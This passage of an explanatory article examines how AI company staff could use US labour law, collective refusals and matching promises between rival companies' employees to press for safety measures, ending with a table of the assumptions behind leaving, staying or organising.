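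He doesn't expect these employees to seek the formal recognition that DeepMind's staff are seeking in London. They could rely on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protects "concerted activities for the purpose of collective bargaining or other mutual aid or protection". Two colleagues acting together can qualify, even without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers whose employer had fired them for walking out of a bitterly cold workshop. The Act usually doesn't protect an employee who complains only for herself, but it can if she speaks for colleagues or tries to start group action.

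The action must also concern the employees' interests as employees. Alexander points out that many safety demands do, including whistleblower protection, the staffing of safety teams and the automation of AI researchers' own jobs. The Supreme Court gave some support to a broad reading in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) by protecting workers who urged colleagues to lobby lawmakers on labour issues, but it added that protection ends when the connection to those interests becomes too weak. A strike solely to keep a dangerous model from the public would probably fall outside the Act. Alexander doubts that a court would accept the argument that a disaster that killed everyone would also worsen working conditions at AI companies.

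Three further limits matter for AI staff:

- **Public warnings.** In a 1953 case known as *Jefferson Standard*, the Supreme Court let a television station dismiss technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking its programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Employees who call a model unsafe would be better protected by this Act if they connected the warning to their working conditions. Whistleblower laws may protect other reports.
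- **Partial refusal.** The labour board and the courts have generally declined to protect people who stay on the job and refuse only part of the work. An engineer who keeps her post but won't train a particular model may have less protection than one who walks out with her team over working conditions.
- **Seniority.** The Act excludes supervisors, and the Supreme Court has also excluded managers. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), it counted professors as managers because they effectively set academic policy. An AI company could make a similar argument about senior researchers, who are the hardest people to replace.

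Alexander is right that an employer may not fire people for a lawful strike over working conditions. But it may hire permanent replacements, who keep the jobs when the strike ends. The strikers then have a right to be recalled as suitable jobs open. If the employer breaks the law, the board can order it to reinstate people with back pay but can't fine it, so a company worth more than a trillion dollars has little to fear from the order alone.

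Alexander expects scarcity to protect AI researchers better than the law does, because replacing a dozen leading researchers would be very expensive and attract national attention. The earlier bargaining calculation supports this only while such people remain expensive to lose. He thinks automation could start to make them obsolete as early as 2027, so he urges them to act quickly.

### Matching promises between rival companies' staff

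Staff at two companies could each promise to refuse the same work if staff at the other company do too. Alexander gives the example of a model design that makes a system's reasoning harder to monitor. If OpenAI's managers insisted on building it because Anthropic otherwise would, organisers at OpenAI could ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would also strike over it. If they agreed, neither company would need to fear the other gaining an advantage by building it first.

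In the earlier example, a matching promise lowers the profit each company gives up. If OpenAI would lose $500 million by abandoning the design alone but only $100 million if Anthropic abandoned it too, the number of credible threats needed would fall from 50 to 10. The reduction would be smaller if Meta or a Chinese company built the design anyway. Alexander accepts that limit but hopes that two companies' staff could set a standard for governments to adopt.

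It would be difficult to check whether the other side was keeping its promise. Model designs are among the industry's most closely guarded secrets, and even METR, with its broad access at Anthropic, isn't entitled to ask employees about model architecture. OpenAI dismissed three researchers while searching for the source of a leak about such a technique. Organisers would need a way to verify promises without exchanging confidential details, perhaps through an assessor both companies had authorised.

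Competition law raises a separate doubt. Alexander hopes that unions could make an agreement, because one between the companies themselves might be illegal. US law exempts much union activity from antitrust rules, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court applied the exemption to a union that acts in its own interest and doesn't combine with groups outside the labour movement. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), it held that a union loses the exemption if it agrees with some employers to impose terms on others.

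A promise that staff made independently to protect their jobs would be easier to defend than one that Altman and Amodei had quietly arranged through them. A promise solely about public safety would again be harder to defend, because it has less to do with work. Alexander concedes that his example may be on the edge of legality. He would still welcome the attempt, since he expects human-level AI to arrive before a court case ends and any penalty to be weak. An engineer deciding whether to join should be more cautious, because anyone who proves harm from an antitrust violation can sue for three times the damage, and no court has yet considered such a promise between AI researchers.

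### Which assumptions hold up

These options differ in how easily an employee can change course. She can organise first, threaten to leave if the company refuses a demand, and resign publicly if it still refuses, but if she resigns first, she can't go back and organise her team. Alexander opposes a general call to quit, but suggests that people who plan to leave consider making a demand and get legal and media advice before they go.

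The table lists what must be true for each position to be right. It omits the moral objection to building dangerous AI because that objection doesn't depend on these predictions.

| Position | Assumption | Record up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | A resignation can reach a large audience | Supported by Coxon's case, but most departures have drawn far less attention |
| Leave | Publicity makes companies more careful | Open; it ended OpenAI's exit terms, but accidents better explain the costly pauses |
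| Leave | Publicity makes a global pause more likely | Open; lawmakers became more interested, but President Trump rejected a slowdown |
| Leave | Losing careful staff does little harm | Open; nobody has compared them with their successors |
| Stay | Worried employees can change costly decisions from inside | Largely contradicted by OpenAI's public disputes; less clear at Anthropic, where leaders share many of the worries |
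| Stay | Less careful people would fill the vacancies | Open; companies don't publish evidence on this |
| Stay | A global pause is unlikely | Plausible, and Mowshowitz agrees, but nobody can put a reliable number on it |
| Stay | Careful companies will pause at the critical moment | Open; Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, then delayed a model for at least six weeks |
| Organise | Companies cannot cheaply replace a large group | Supported by salaries and vacancies in 2026, though automation may change this |
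| Organise | Enough staff will act against their financial interests | Open; OpenAI's near-unanimous revolt in 2023 protected the value of their shares |
| Organise | Publicity makes it costly to punish organisers | Contradicted by Google's dismissals over Nimbus; untested for a large group of leading AI researchers |
| Organise | Staff at rival companies can make and keep matching promises | Untested; the 2026 letter showed that they can sign a common text |
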